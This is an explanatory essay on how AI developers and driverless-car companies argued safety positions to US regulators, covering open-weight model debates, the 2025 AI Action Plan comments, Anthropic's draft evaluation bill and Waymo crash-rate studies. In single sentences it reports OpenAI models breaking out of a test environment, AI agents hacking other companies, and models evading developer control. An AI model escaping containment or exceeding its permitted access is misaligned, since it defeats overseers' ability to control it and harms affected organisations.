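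OpenAI (2024) based its argument on a case in which it and Microsoft had found hackers working for foreign governments who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would never have seen them. Only a company that controls access to its models could supply this evidence. It would have been stronger if OpenAI had said how much the models had helped the hackers, or whether the hackers had moved to another company's model.

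OpenAI wanted developers to test for catastrophic risks in any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. It didn't ask for a ban on open weights, but it wanted the tests of open models to include changes that a malicious user might make. OpenAI opposed such tests for cheaper models, saying that they would cost small developers too much and that the risk was low. It conceded that the weaker safeguards on open models had "limited consequences" for now, because its own best models were not especially dangerous.

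The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the NTIA to be wary when companies that wanted protection from competition warned about open models. Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest in the issue because it had invested in Mistral.

### How the NTIA used the comments

The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It advised the government to monitor the risks, set thresholds in advance, and keep the option of restricting certain models later.

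The NTIA took its method partly from the comments. Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce had all asked it to consider only marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what already exists. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), written by scholars who had no model to sell, made the same request. Meta had proposed comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology. The NTIA added a comparison with open models already in circulation, since a restriction can only work on a model that nobody has published yet. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to release another.

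The NTIA needed to know how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, because that is roughly how long officials have to act after a dangerous ability first appears. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Stability AI, which published open models, gave examples of eight to ten months. Meta said that nobody could make a general estimate. The NTIA sensibly did not choose between them, but wrote that the lag was "months or years" and recommended that the government measure it.

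The report contains a sample decision table for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Its two inputs are how much training the person would need and how hard the materials are to obtain. For example, if a model might enable someone with a master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal limits, officials should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. With a table like this, a vendor who thinks a model is safe can supply test results instead of arguing about openness in general.

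But the NTIA acknowledged that, under the plan, proof of danger may come only after a company has published the weights, when restrictions no longer help. Its answer was to test the best closed models as an early warning. The agency would therefore depend on companies like OpenAI for evidence that could be used to restrict their open rivals.

Some commenters were content to wait, but the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to prevent the wide release of weights for high-risk models.

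### How positions moved in 2025

IBM's position changed little. In its 2025 comment on the US AI Action Plan, it wrote that open weights would enable breakthroughs "that increase safety". *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) studied responses to the same request and found the industry "far from monolithic". Carvão is a former IBM executive.

Meta's and OpenAI's positions moved closer together. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open AI good for the world and pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, didn't make its money by selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it published.

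In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but kept its strongest models closed. Before the release, it retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It had recommended this kind of test to the NTIA.

### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones. According to press reports, US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) opposed restrictions. Its 25 original signatories included Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

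The signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) mentions a closed-model failure from that month, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. But OpenAI could still shut those models down, which it could not have done with copies on other people's computers. The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights once they are published.

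OpenAI and Google were not among the letter's first signatories. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models. Both companies signed within days, after the press had reported their absence, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI could sign without abandoning its 2024 position because the letter objected to "premature restrictions" but not to testing.

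Anthropic, which has published no weights for its Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and opposed the ban, arguing that the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

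Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter's best examples come from software, where a defender can often fix a fault soon after finding it. Both sides could therefore be right about different dangers. Amodei thought that tests before release should settle the matter.

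Critics doubted Amodei's motives because he also wanted the government to act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He said distillation helps China get around limits on its supply of advanced chips. But Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude, so a crackdown would also protect its sales. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, regards distillation as learning rather than theft and argues that Anthropic's proposals would remove what makes open models good.

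### Do safety views follow revenue?

Most of the positions fit the companies' interests. Meta and IBM, which earned money from products that cheap models make more useful, emphasised scrutiny, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold access to their models, emphasised control. Google and Microsoft profited from both open and closed models and took positions in between. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips and, as Axios points out, gains from every additional model that needs them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026), all the model developers among the first signatories already published weights.

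This is a suggestive pattern but a weak test. It covers only seven companies, and almost any cautious statement by Google or Microsoft would have counted as a position in between. Some of the evidence also points the other way:

- Anthropic opposed a ban that, as Amodei noted, would have protected American AI companies from competition.
- OpenAI proposed tests that would have applied to its own most expensive models.
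- OpenAI and Google signed a letter in favour of products that compete with theirs.
- Meta withheld some models on safety grounds.

None of these actions required the companies to give up much. Audiobox was a minor product for Meta, and the letter was not binding. Opposing the ban was probably the biggest sacrifice, because Chinese open models were a cheap alternative to Claude and Anthropic had a lot of revenue to protect. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put the company's annual revenue rate at $7 billion, up from $1 billion.

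Revenue evidently doesn't explain the whole dispute over open weights, because organisations with no models to sell also disagreed. The Center for AI Policy wanted to keep high-risk weights private, while the nonprofit research group EleutherAI told the NTIA that restrictions would have significant drawbacks and little benefit. EleutherAI publishes open models, so it wasn't neutral, but it had no sales to defend.

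Beliefs may also have shaped the business models. A founder who fears misuse has a reason to keep weights private, and will then need to sell access. OpenAI's history gives this explanation some support. In 2019, before it had a product to protect, it delayed publishing the full weights of GPT-2 because it worried about misuse. It published them after seeing no significant misuse. In 2020 it released GPT-3 only through a paid service, its first product, saying that the income would pay for research and that it could respond to misuse. The revenue then gave OpenAI another reason to keep its best models closed.

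The changes in 2025 don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Meta became more cautious as models became more capable, but training them also became more expensive, and Meta had said in 2024 that capability or cost could be a reason not to publish a model's weights.

### What the NTIA could learn from rivals

The companies disagreed less about the facts than about how much they mattered. Outsiders find faults in open models, as Meta said, and OpenAI could cut off hackers because it controlled access. The NTIA could accept both claims and still not know which effect was larger. To find out, it would need figures that neither company gave, such as how many people keep using an old version of an open model after someone finds a serious fault in it, and how much misuse the providers of closed models fail to detect.

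A company's concessions against its own interest are more useful to a regulator than its main argument. Meta admitted that it couldn't patch open models, and the signatories of the 2026 letter admitted that nobody can recall them. OpenAI said that open weights had helped academic research. A regulator can rely on these points with some confidence because the companies had good reason to dispute them if they could.

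Agreement among companies is harder to interpret, because rivals can share an interest. Meta and Microsoft both asked for the marginal-risk test, which makes restrictions on open models harder to justify, and both had a business reason to want those models available. The Stanford scholars' support is therefore better evidence than the companies' that the test is sound.

Most of the large developers also favoured testing the most capable models, which they could easily afford, but their proposals differed. Meta wanted common standards to guide its own decisions about release. In 2024 OpenAI wanted developers to assess their own models and reduce any serious risk before release. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would make the tests compulsory, and Amodei acknowledged that compulsory tests would work only if China took part.

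## The US AI Action Plan: what companies asked for when the government wanted fewer rules

The government hadn't yet decided whether to restrict open weights when the NTIA asked about them in 2024. But when the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, it had already chosen the plan's direction. President Trump had cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which called for safety tests of powerful new models, and on 23 January he ordered an "AI Action Plan" within 180 days.

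The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its request for information on 6 February. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the plan would support America's "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Comments closed on 15 March, and in April the government published 10,068 of them.

### How the request shaped the answers

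Companies that wanted fewer rules could simply agree with the request, but any company proposing a new rule had to explain how it would help America stay ahead. Vice President J.D. Vance had already warned a Paris summit against "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

OpenAI (2025) opened with a quotation from Trump's order and cited Vance in its first paragraph. Google (2025) also quoted Vance, and complained that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic (2025) did discuss risks, but presented them as matters of national security. Platformer saw this as a way to disguise safety concerns so that the government would accept them.

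Platformer also reported that the word "safety" appeared only once in OpenAI's submission and once in Google's. OpenAI's actually used it at least three times, but one use was in the name of a government institute, and two were in a request to defend American companies' interests in international standards bodies and to encourage "pro-growth" policies abroad.

Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who defended OpenAI's submission by saying the company was "crafting their communication to the audience". If he was right, the shortage of safety arguments in this docket is weak evidence that companies saw little danger, and a company's talk of beating China doesn't show that China was its main concern.

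### What six companies asked for

Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also responded. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarises Andreessen Horowitz's requests. Meta didn't publicise its submission, as Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, but it gave Platformer a copy. Carvão and colleagues quote Meta and Microsoft at length.

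| Request | Company | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Give federal law priority over state laws on advanced models | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Innovation and competition, especially with China |
| Keep federal safety testing voluntary | OpenAI, Google | Competitiveness, and flexible standards |
| Require testing if evidence shows critical security risks | Anthropic | Safety: biological weapons and cyberattacks |
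| Protect companies that cooperate with federal testers from liability | OpenAI | Competitiveness and legal certainty |
| Don't hold developers responsible for users' misuse | Google | Developers often can't see or control how people use a model |
| Punish harmful uses and leave development alone | Andreessen Horowitz | Start-ups' costs and competition with China |
| Oppose disclosures that reveal trade secrets or ways around safeguards | Google | Safety and commercial secrecy |
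| Fund federal work on measurement and standards | Microsoft | Customers must trust AI before they adopt it |

OpenAI supported its case against state laws by citing 781 AI-related bills that legislators had introduced that year. The number overstates the burden, since most bills never pass and "AI-related" covers far more than the safety of advanced models. OpenAI wanted protection from a narrower group of laws, those on the security of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Its example was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor had already vetoed. OpenAI argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones and could therefore weaken national security. The enforcement point is plausible, but OpenAI didn't name a safety requirement that would slow its work, and it didn't estimate the delay.

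Google wanted a national framework to replace state laws on frontier models, though Transformer thought it unclear what Google wanted the framework to contain. If Congress overrode state laws before agreeing on federal ones, there might be no specific safety duties for a while. IBM also asked for federal law to override state laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Ramaswamy and colleagues would let states police harmful conduct but have the federal government regulate models. Anthropic did not ask the government to override state laws.

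On testing, OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would receive intelligence about threats, easier routes to government contracts and protection from state laws. Google also supported voluntary tests. To avoid duplicate testing under foreign rules, it wanted a developer to work with its home government on one rigorous assessment that other countries would accept. This could save effort without reducing safety if the assessment is good. But if tests at home are voluntary, foreign regulators would rely on a process that the home government can't compel a company to complete.

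Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks, and asked the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence. It reported that tests of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in the ability to support parts of biological weapons development. This admission deserves more weight than Anthropic's criticism of a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek, because Anthropic had a commercial reason not to make it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's free R1 model had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, but conceded that R1 did not itself have capabilities that threatened national security.

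The disagreement about liability is mainly about who can prevent the harm. Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, so developers shouldn't answer for misuse by customers. That conclusion is sensible if a hospital ignores the instructions for using a model. But if someone gets dangerous advice because the developer's filter is weak, the developer is responsible under Google's principle, since it designed the filter and can best improve it.

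Ramaswamy and colleagues compared AI to computers. They wrote that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law forbids using one to hurt people. This approach works fairly well for fraud, where a court can compensate the victim, but badly for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because punishment would come too late. Computers are also a convenient comparison for a firm that invests in AI developers. Medical devices would be a less convenient one, because the FDA regulates how companies design them without waiting for a patient to be injured.

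Google warned that some mandatory disclosures could give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. A detailed description of a filter might do that, but a summary of test results would be much less useful to an attacker. Google combined this objection with one about trade secrets, which made it harder to tell how much of the information was dangerous. It did accept publishing model cards and technical reports, which it called an industry norm.

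Although Microsoft opposed broad regulation, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that it supported laws against deepfake fraud.

### When competition with China is a safety argument

A claim about China can also be a claim about safety, such as the substitution argument that strict rules would drive users from American models to more dangerous Chinese ones. OpenAI came close to making this argument when it wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and other crimes, but it didn't show that any state safety law would cause people to switch.

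Companies also disagreed about how export controls would affect competition with China. Meta told the government that controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standards, while Anthropic wanted controls on certain model weights and stricter limits on chips to slow China down. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for some of their favoured policies before DeepSeek became well known. DeepSeek's success may have strengthened their case for those policies.

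### The Harvard study of the responses

Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely. Of these, 16 came from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital groups, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. The researchers also ran all 10,068 responses through Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. It gave each comment up to two labels from a list of six worldviews:

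- accelerationists, who want speed and few rules
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability
- open AI innovators, who favour open models and shared data
- safety advocates, who worry about long-term and catastrophic risks
- public interest AI, for comments about rights and the distribution of benefits
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset

The model discarded 485 comments as off-topic, too vague or not serious. After some manual corrections, the researchers had 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", a group that included thousands of individuals.

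Researchers found that companies mostly agreed on American leadership, more infrastructure and light regulation, but disagreed about how to earn public trust. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards acceleration, while Microsoft, IBM and Intel, which sell to businesses, emphasised trust and documentation more. The investors were the most opposed to regulation, and Anthropic was unusual in stressing safety. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination, while many civil society groups wanted audits for bias and ways for injured people to seek redress. Another 463 comments fitted only one worldview. Most of these were strongly hostile to how companies were developing AI, and many called its use of copyrighted work theft.

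Companies labelled responsible AI advocates didn't necessarily want binding rules. IBM counted as one although it wanted voluntary impact assessments in place of mandatory outside audits. Carvão and colleagues also go further than the evidence in places in their close reading. They describe Anthropic as an advocate of mandatory evaluations without stressing that it made them conditional on evidence. They also quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but the wording in the version Anthropic published is "significantly harm".

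The automatic labels are even less certain. In an initial check, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time, but only about 85 percent of the time on the worldview. The researchers then refined their instructions, which may have improved the results. But even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right, because two models can make the same mistake.

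The refined instructions told Gemini to label comments about a global AI race or export controls as coming from national security hawks. A commenter who presented a safety proposal in the White House's preferred language could therefore get the same label as one who cared only about winning the race, although their second labels might partly distinguish them.

For the automatic sorting, the researchers also put trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo under civil society, so the category is a poor measure of what people without a commercial interest want. This grouping probably changed the totals only slightly, because individuals vastly outnumbered trade associations. It matters more for studying industry, since many companies speak mainly through their associations. The close reading is more useful for that purpose because it treats six associations as a separate group.

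### The July 2025 plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. It supported faster permits for data centres, wider use of AI in government, open models, and federal evaluation of advanced models for national security risks. It did not make testing compulsory or give developers a liability shield. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, but the plan did not override those rules. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could do that.

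Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. The administration had announced its general direction before anyone commented, and companies adapted their answers to it, so some of the overlap may be due to the White House's influence on the companies.

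Even when the plan matches a company's specific request, the idea could have come from several places. The plan called for a centre where companies and the government could share information about AI security threats. Anthropic had asked for channels modelled on similar centres in other industries, and the investment firm True Ventures had proposed one for AI by name. Officials could also have thought of it themselves, since other industries already had such centres.

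The comments are more likely to have influenced the plan on federal testing, because the administration had seemed to be moving away from it. When the comments arrived, the administration was cutting the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the institute, OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it, and Google wanted the department to keep its ability to evaluate models. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and the plan gave it a continuing role in testing. But Transformer reports that a coalition of trade and advocacy groups had separately warned the commerce secretary against cuts to the institute's parent agency. The comments alone can't show who persuaded officials to keep the institute, or whether officials already intended to.

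### The later request for rules that hinder AI

In September 2025 OSTP issued a second request for comment, this time on federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for online businesses, praised the Action Plan and its "light-touch national framework".

OpenAI (2025) devoted most of its October answer to electricity and manufacturing, but it also made two of the most specific safety arguments in any of these dockets. Both were about rules that could prevent a company from testing its own models.

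The first concerned export law, under which sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A company might therefore need a licence to have a foreign specialist check whether a model gives dangerous advice about chemical weapons. OpenAI asked for a general authorisation that would let vetted staff do this work.

The second concerned child sexual abuse material. To find out whether an image generator will produce it, a tester may have to try to generate it, and succeeding could be a crime. OpenAI wanted immunity for legitimate tests conducted under strict containment, with procedures approved by the Justice Department or a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

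In both arguments, OpenAI identifies a rule, a safety task it obstructs and a limited remedy. The regulator can check these claims with export officials and prosecutors without accepting OpenAI's general views on regulation. OpenAI would have made a stronger case if it had said how many tests it had delayed or abandoned. A careless company could also misuse immunity, so the outside approval is an important part of the proposal.

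In the same answer, OpenAI again asked for protection from state laws on frontier safety, this time for companies that worked with CAISI. It also wanted to exempt sensitive technical data shared with CAISI from freedom of information requests. The exemption could encourage companies to be frank with the government, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the voluntary arrangement worked.

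### OpenAI and Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

Both companies had asked for stricter rules two years earlier, in June 2023, when they answered an NTIA request for comment on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, which Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate a month before. Anthropic wanted mandatory outside testing of advanced systems before release, and wanted developers to report large training runs to the government.

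By March 2025 OpenAI wanted cooperation to be voluntary and no longer mentioned licences. Anthropic still accepted compulsory testing, but only if evidence of critical risks emerged. OpenAI kept to the voluntary approach in October 2025, and the open-weights letter it signed in July 2026 also contained no request for compulsory tests.

Anthropic moved back towards compulsion. Amodei called for mandatory tests in July 2026, and in October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company was promoting to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how it would work:

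1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them, provided they remain independent.
2. An evaluator looks for the potential to cause at least $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
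3. The evaluator reports such a danger to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
4. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release.

The power to stop a release goes well beyond what Anthropic requested in 2025. But the draft would also protect developers by preventing any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Evaluators who depend on a developer for income may also hesitate to report bad news about its product.

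Anthropic can point to new evidence to explain why it returned to asking for stricter rules. In 2025 it said testing should become compulsory if critical risks appeared, and TechSpot mentions numerous later incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies. New evidence is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic asked for less between 2023 and 2025, since models became more capable during that period.

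It is also harder to apply to OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI wanted licences for more capable future models, and by 2025 the models were much more capable. The company could reply that it had gained experience in releasing models and that DeepSeek had made delay more harmful. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made a lost-benefit argument, but a very general one. Transformer reports that he told Axios the biggest risk of AI might be "missing out on the opportunity".

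The timing fits a change in politics better. Both companies made weaker requests within two months of Trump taking office. When Anthropic's draft bill became public in October 2026, Trump had already announced a voluntary safety pact, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Anthropic's bill is moderate compared with Sanders's proposal, and lawmakers might pass it instead of something stricter.

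The 2025 submissions don't settle whether companies had talked about AI risk to win rules that would keep out competitors. Transformer argued that the submissions should end that theory, but a company that wanted licences as a barrier to newcomers would also have stopped asking for them once the government was clearly not going to introduce them.

California is a better comparison because its legislature wanted rules while the White House wanted to remove them. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on transparency about frontier safety, while OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic's record there isn't wholly consistent, since it had declined to support the stricter SB 1047 without amendments and was lukewarm about the amended version. But OpenAI resisted state rules even when lawmakers favoured them, so its answers to the White House were probably not just an attempt to please the administration.

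## Driverless cars: a safety claim that can be checked against crash data

Few of the companies that answered the White House gave figures to show that a rule would leave people less safe. Developers of driverless cars can give such figures, because police record crashes and governments count road deaths. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), whose members include Waymo, cited more than 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. It said that automated vehicles "do not speed, they do not text" and do not drive drunk or tired. By this reasoning, if automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, a rule that delays them would lead to more deaths.

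This lost-benefit argument works only if the automated driver crashes less than the people it replaces and the rule is what holds it back. Crash data now show fairly convincingly that the cars of one company, Waymo, crash less than human drivers on the roads where Waymo operates. It is much less clear that federal rules held Waymo back.

### What the industry asked NHTSA to change

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles and investigates defects. In 2019 it asked for comments on standards that hindered automated cars. Cars had to meet nearly 75 standards, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and many were written for vehicles with a licensed driver, a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo asked the agency to "move promptly to remove barriers while ensuring safety".

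In March 2025, AVIA and other industry groups sent a broader request to NHTSA's parent, the Transportation Department. In their letter, published by the Consumer Technology Association (2025), they promised that automated vehicles would make travel safer. Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025) quotes the groups' warning that inconsistent federal and state rules were "risking safety gaps". The quoted passages include no example of such a gap, but some of the groups' requests were specific. For example, they wanted self-driving trucks to use warning beacons on the cab, because existing rules require a driver to get out and place warning devices on the road. The department could test that proposal by measuring how early approaching drivers notice each kind of warning.

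NHTSA has started to rewrite the standards. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would no longer require a brake pedal in cars without manual controls. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance as any other, and their parking brakes would still have to hold them on a steep slope for five minutes. Removing the pedal has a plausible safety benefit, since a passenger could press it by accident. NHTSA proposed similar changes in 2026 to standards on gear selection, windscreens and tyres.

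These standards did not keep Waymo's robotaxis off the road, however, because those cars have steering wheels and pedals. The standards mainly affected companies that wanted to build cars without these controls. Those companies could apply for an exemption, which the law allows if a vehicle is as safe overall as one that meets the standards, according to guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). Removing the steering wheel may make a car cheaper or roomier, but Waymo's crash record is not evidence that removing it saves lives.

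The industry had a more direct effect on AV STEP, a voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. Under NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), participating companies would have undergone an independent assessment and reported to the agency and the public. In return, they could have received exemptions from the vehicle standards.

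The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the US as well as some developers of automated ones, presented its comment as a way to improve the programme's safety outcomes. But it warned that for most applicants the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits of joining. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, wrote that the programme added burdens "without providing any meaningful regulatory or safety benefits". Other commenters wanted more oversight:

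- The National Safety Council, a nonprofit safety organisation, wanted participation to be mandatory.
- NACTO's *Cities Deserve a Say in AV STEP Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* asked for strong local oversight and greater transparency on behalf of city transport officials.
- A federation of 37 transport unions set out its objections in the Transportation Trades Department's *NHTSA's Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025).

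NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving but concluded from the industry's comments that few companies would join. Commenters had also disagreed about the independent assessors and about how much to leave to the states. Because the programme was voluntary, companies could defeat it by saying they would stay out, without showing that it would make anyone less safe. They could not have done this under the National Safety Council's version.

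### The order that made crashes public

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and brake, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system does all the driving itself, at least in some conditions. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they need no human driver within set limits, such as a particular part of a city.

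NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) currently gives a company five days to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and companies must report many less serious crashes monthly. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

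This version took effect in June 2025 and requires less than the earlier ones. Companies used to have to report any contact involving a driverless car, even a scrape to its underside while turning into a car park. They now report minor damage only if it probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if their car did the hitting. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. The new administration had reportedly considered scrapping the order. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed its survival but objected that the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

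### How often Waymo's cars crash

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, which they calculated from police reports and state mileage data. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of intersection crashes with a reported injury was 96 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent (roughly, the range of values that fit the data). For intersection crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction was 91 percent, with an interval of 76 to 98 percent. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 crash types they examined.

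The study went through peer review, but its authors work for Waymo. They had to choose how to construct the human benchmark, including how to allow for crashes that people never report to the police. They had less freedom over Waymo's side of the comparison, because they used the crashes the company had reported to NHTSA.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, published an outside check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving, which left 736. They then read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Without this step the comparison would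 have been unfair to Waymo, because people report only about half of all crashes to the police.

Of the 736, 159 passed, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. These cars drove about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on the same kinds of road in the same areas, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean Waymo crashed as often as human drivers.

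| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car ran into it from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
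| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is clear, but the study included too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show whether Waymo was safer or more dangerous for them. Waymo has driven much further since then, and it reports that, up to June 2026, it had 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had.

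Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but the researchers' decisions fit the other evidence. Police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and 16 percent of those they rejected. The injury figures overstate Waymo's safety because nearly half of its 64 crashed cars were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The empty cars don't affect the 68 percent figure for all crashes.

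Waymo's advantage also seemed to vary widely between cities. Its crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Some of this variation may come from differences in which human crashes were reported. The reporting threshold for property damage was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California, so the police in Phoenix probably recorded more minor crashes by human drivers. For injury crashes, where the threshold should matter less, Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower in Phoenix and 76 percent lower in San Francisco.

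The two studies are not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues used their own method, but they relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage figures for almost the same period as the Waymo study. The agreement between the studies is good evidence that Waymo's researchers did not get their result by choosing a favourable method, but it can't rule out errors in the data Waymo supplied.

### Other companies, new roads and fatal crashes

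Waymo's record is not evidence about its rivals, which may use different sensors, train their software on different data or drive on harder roads. Teoh and colleagues also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. They couldn't calculate crash rates for either company because only Waymo published the mileage they needed. Cruise's 50 crashes could reflect a good record or a bad one, depending on how far its cars had driven.

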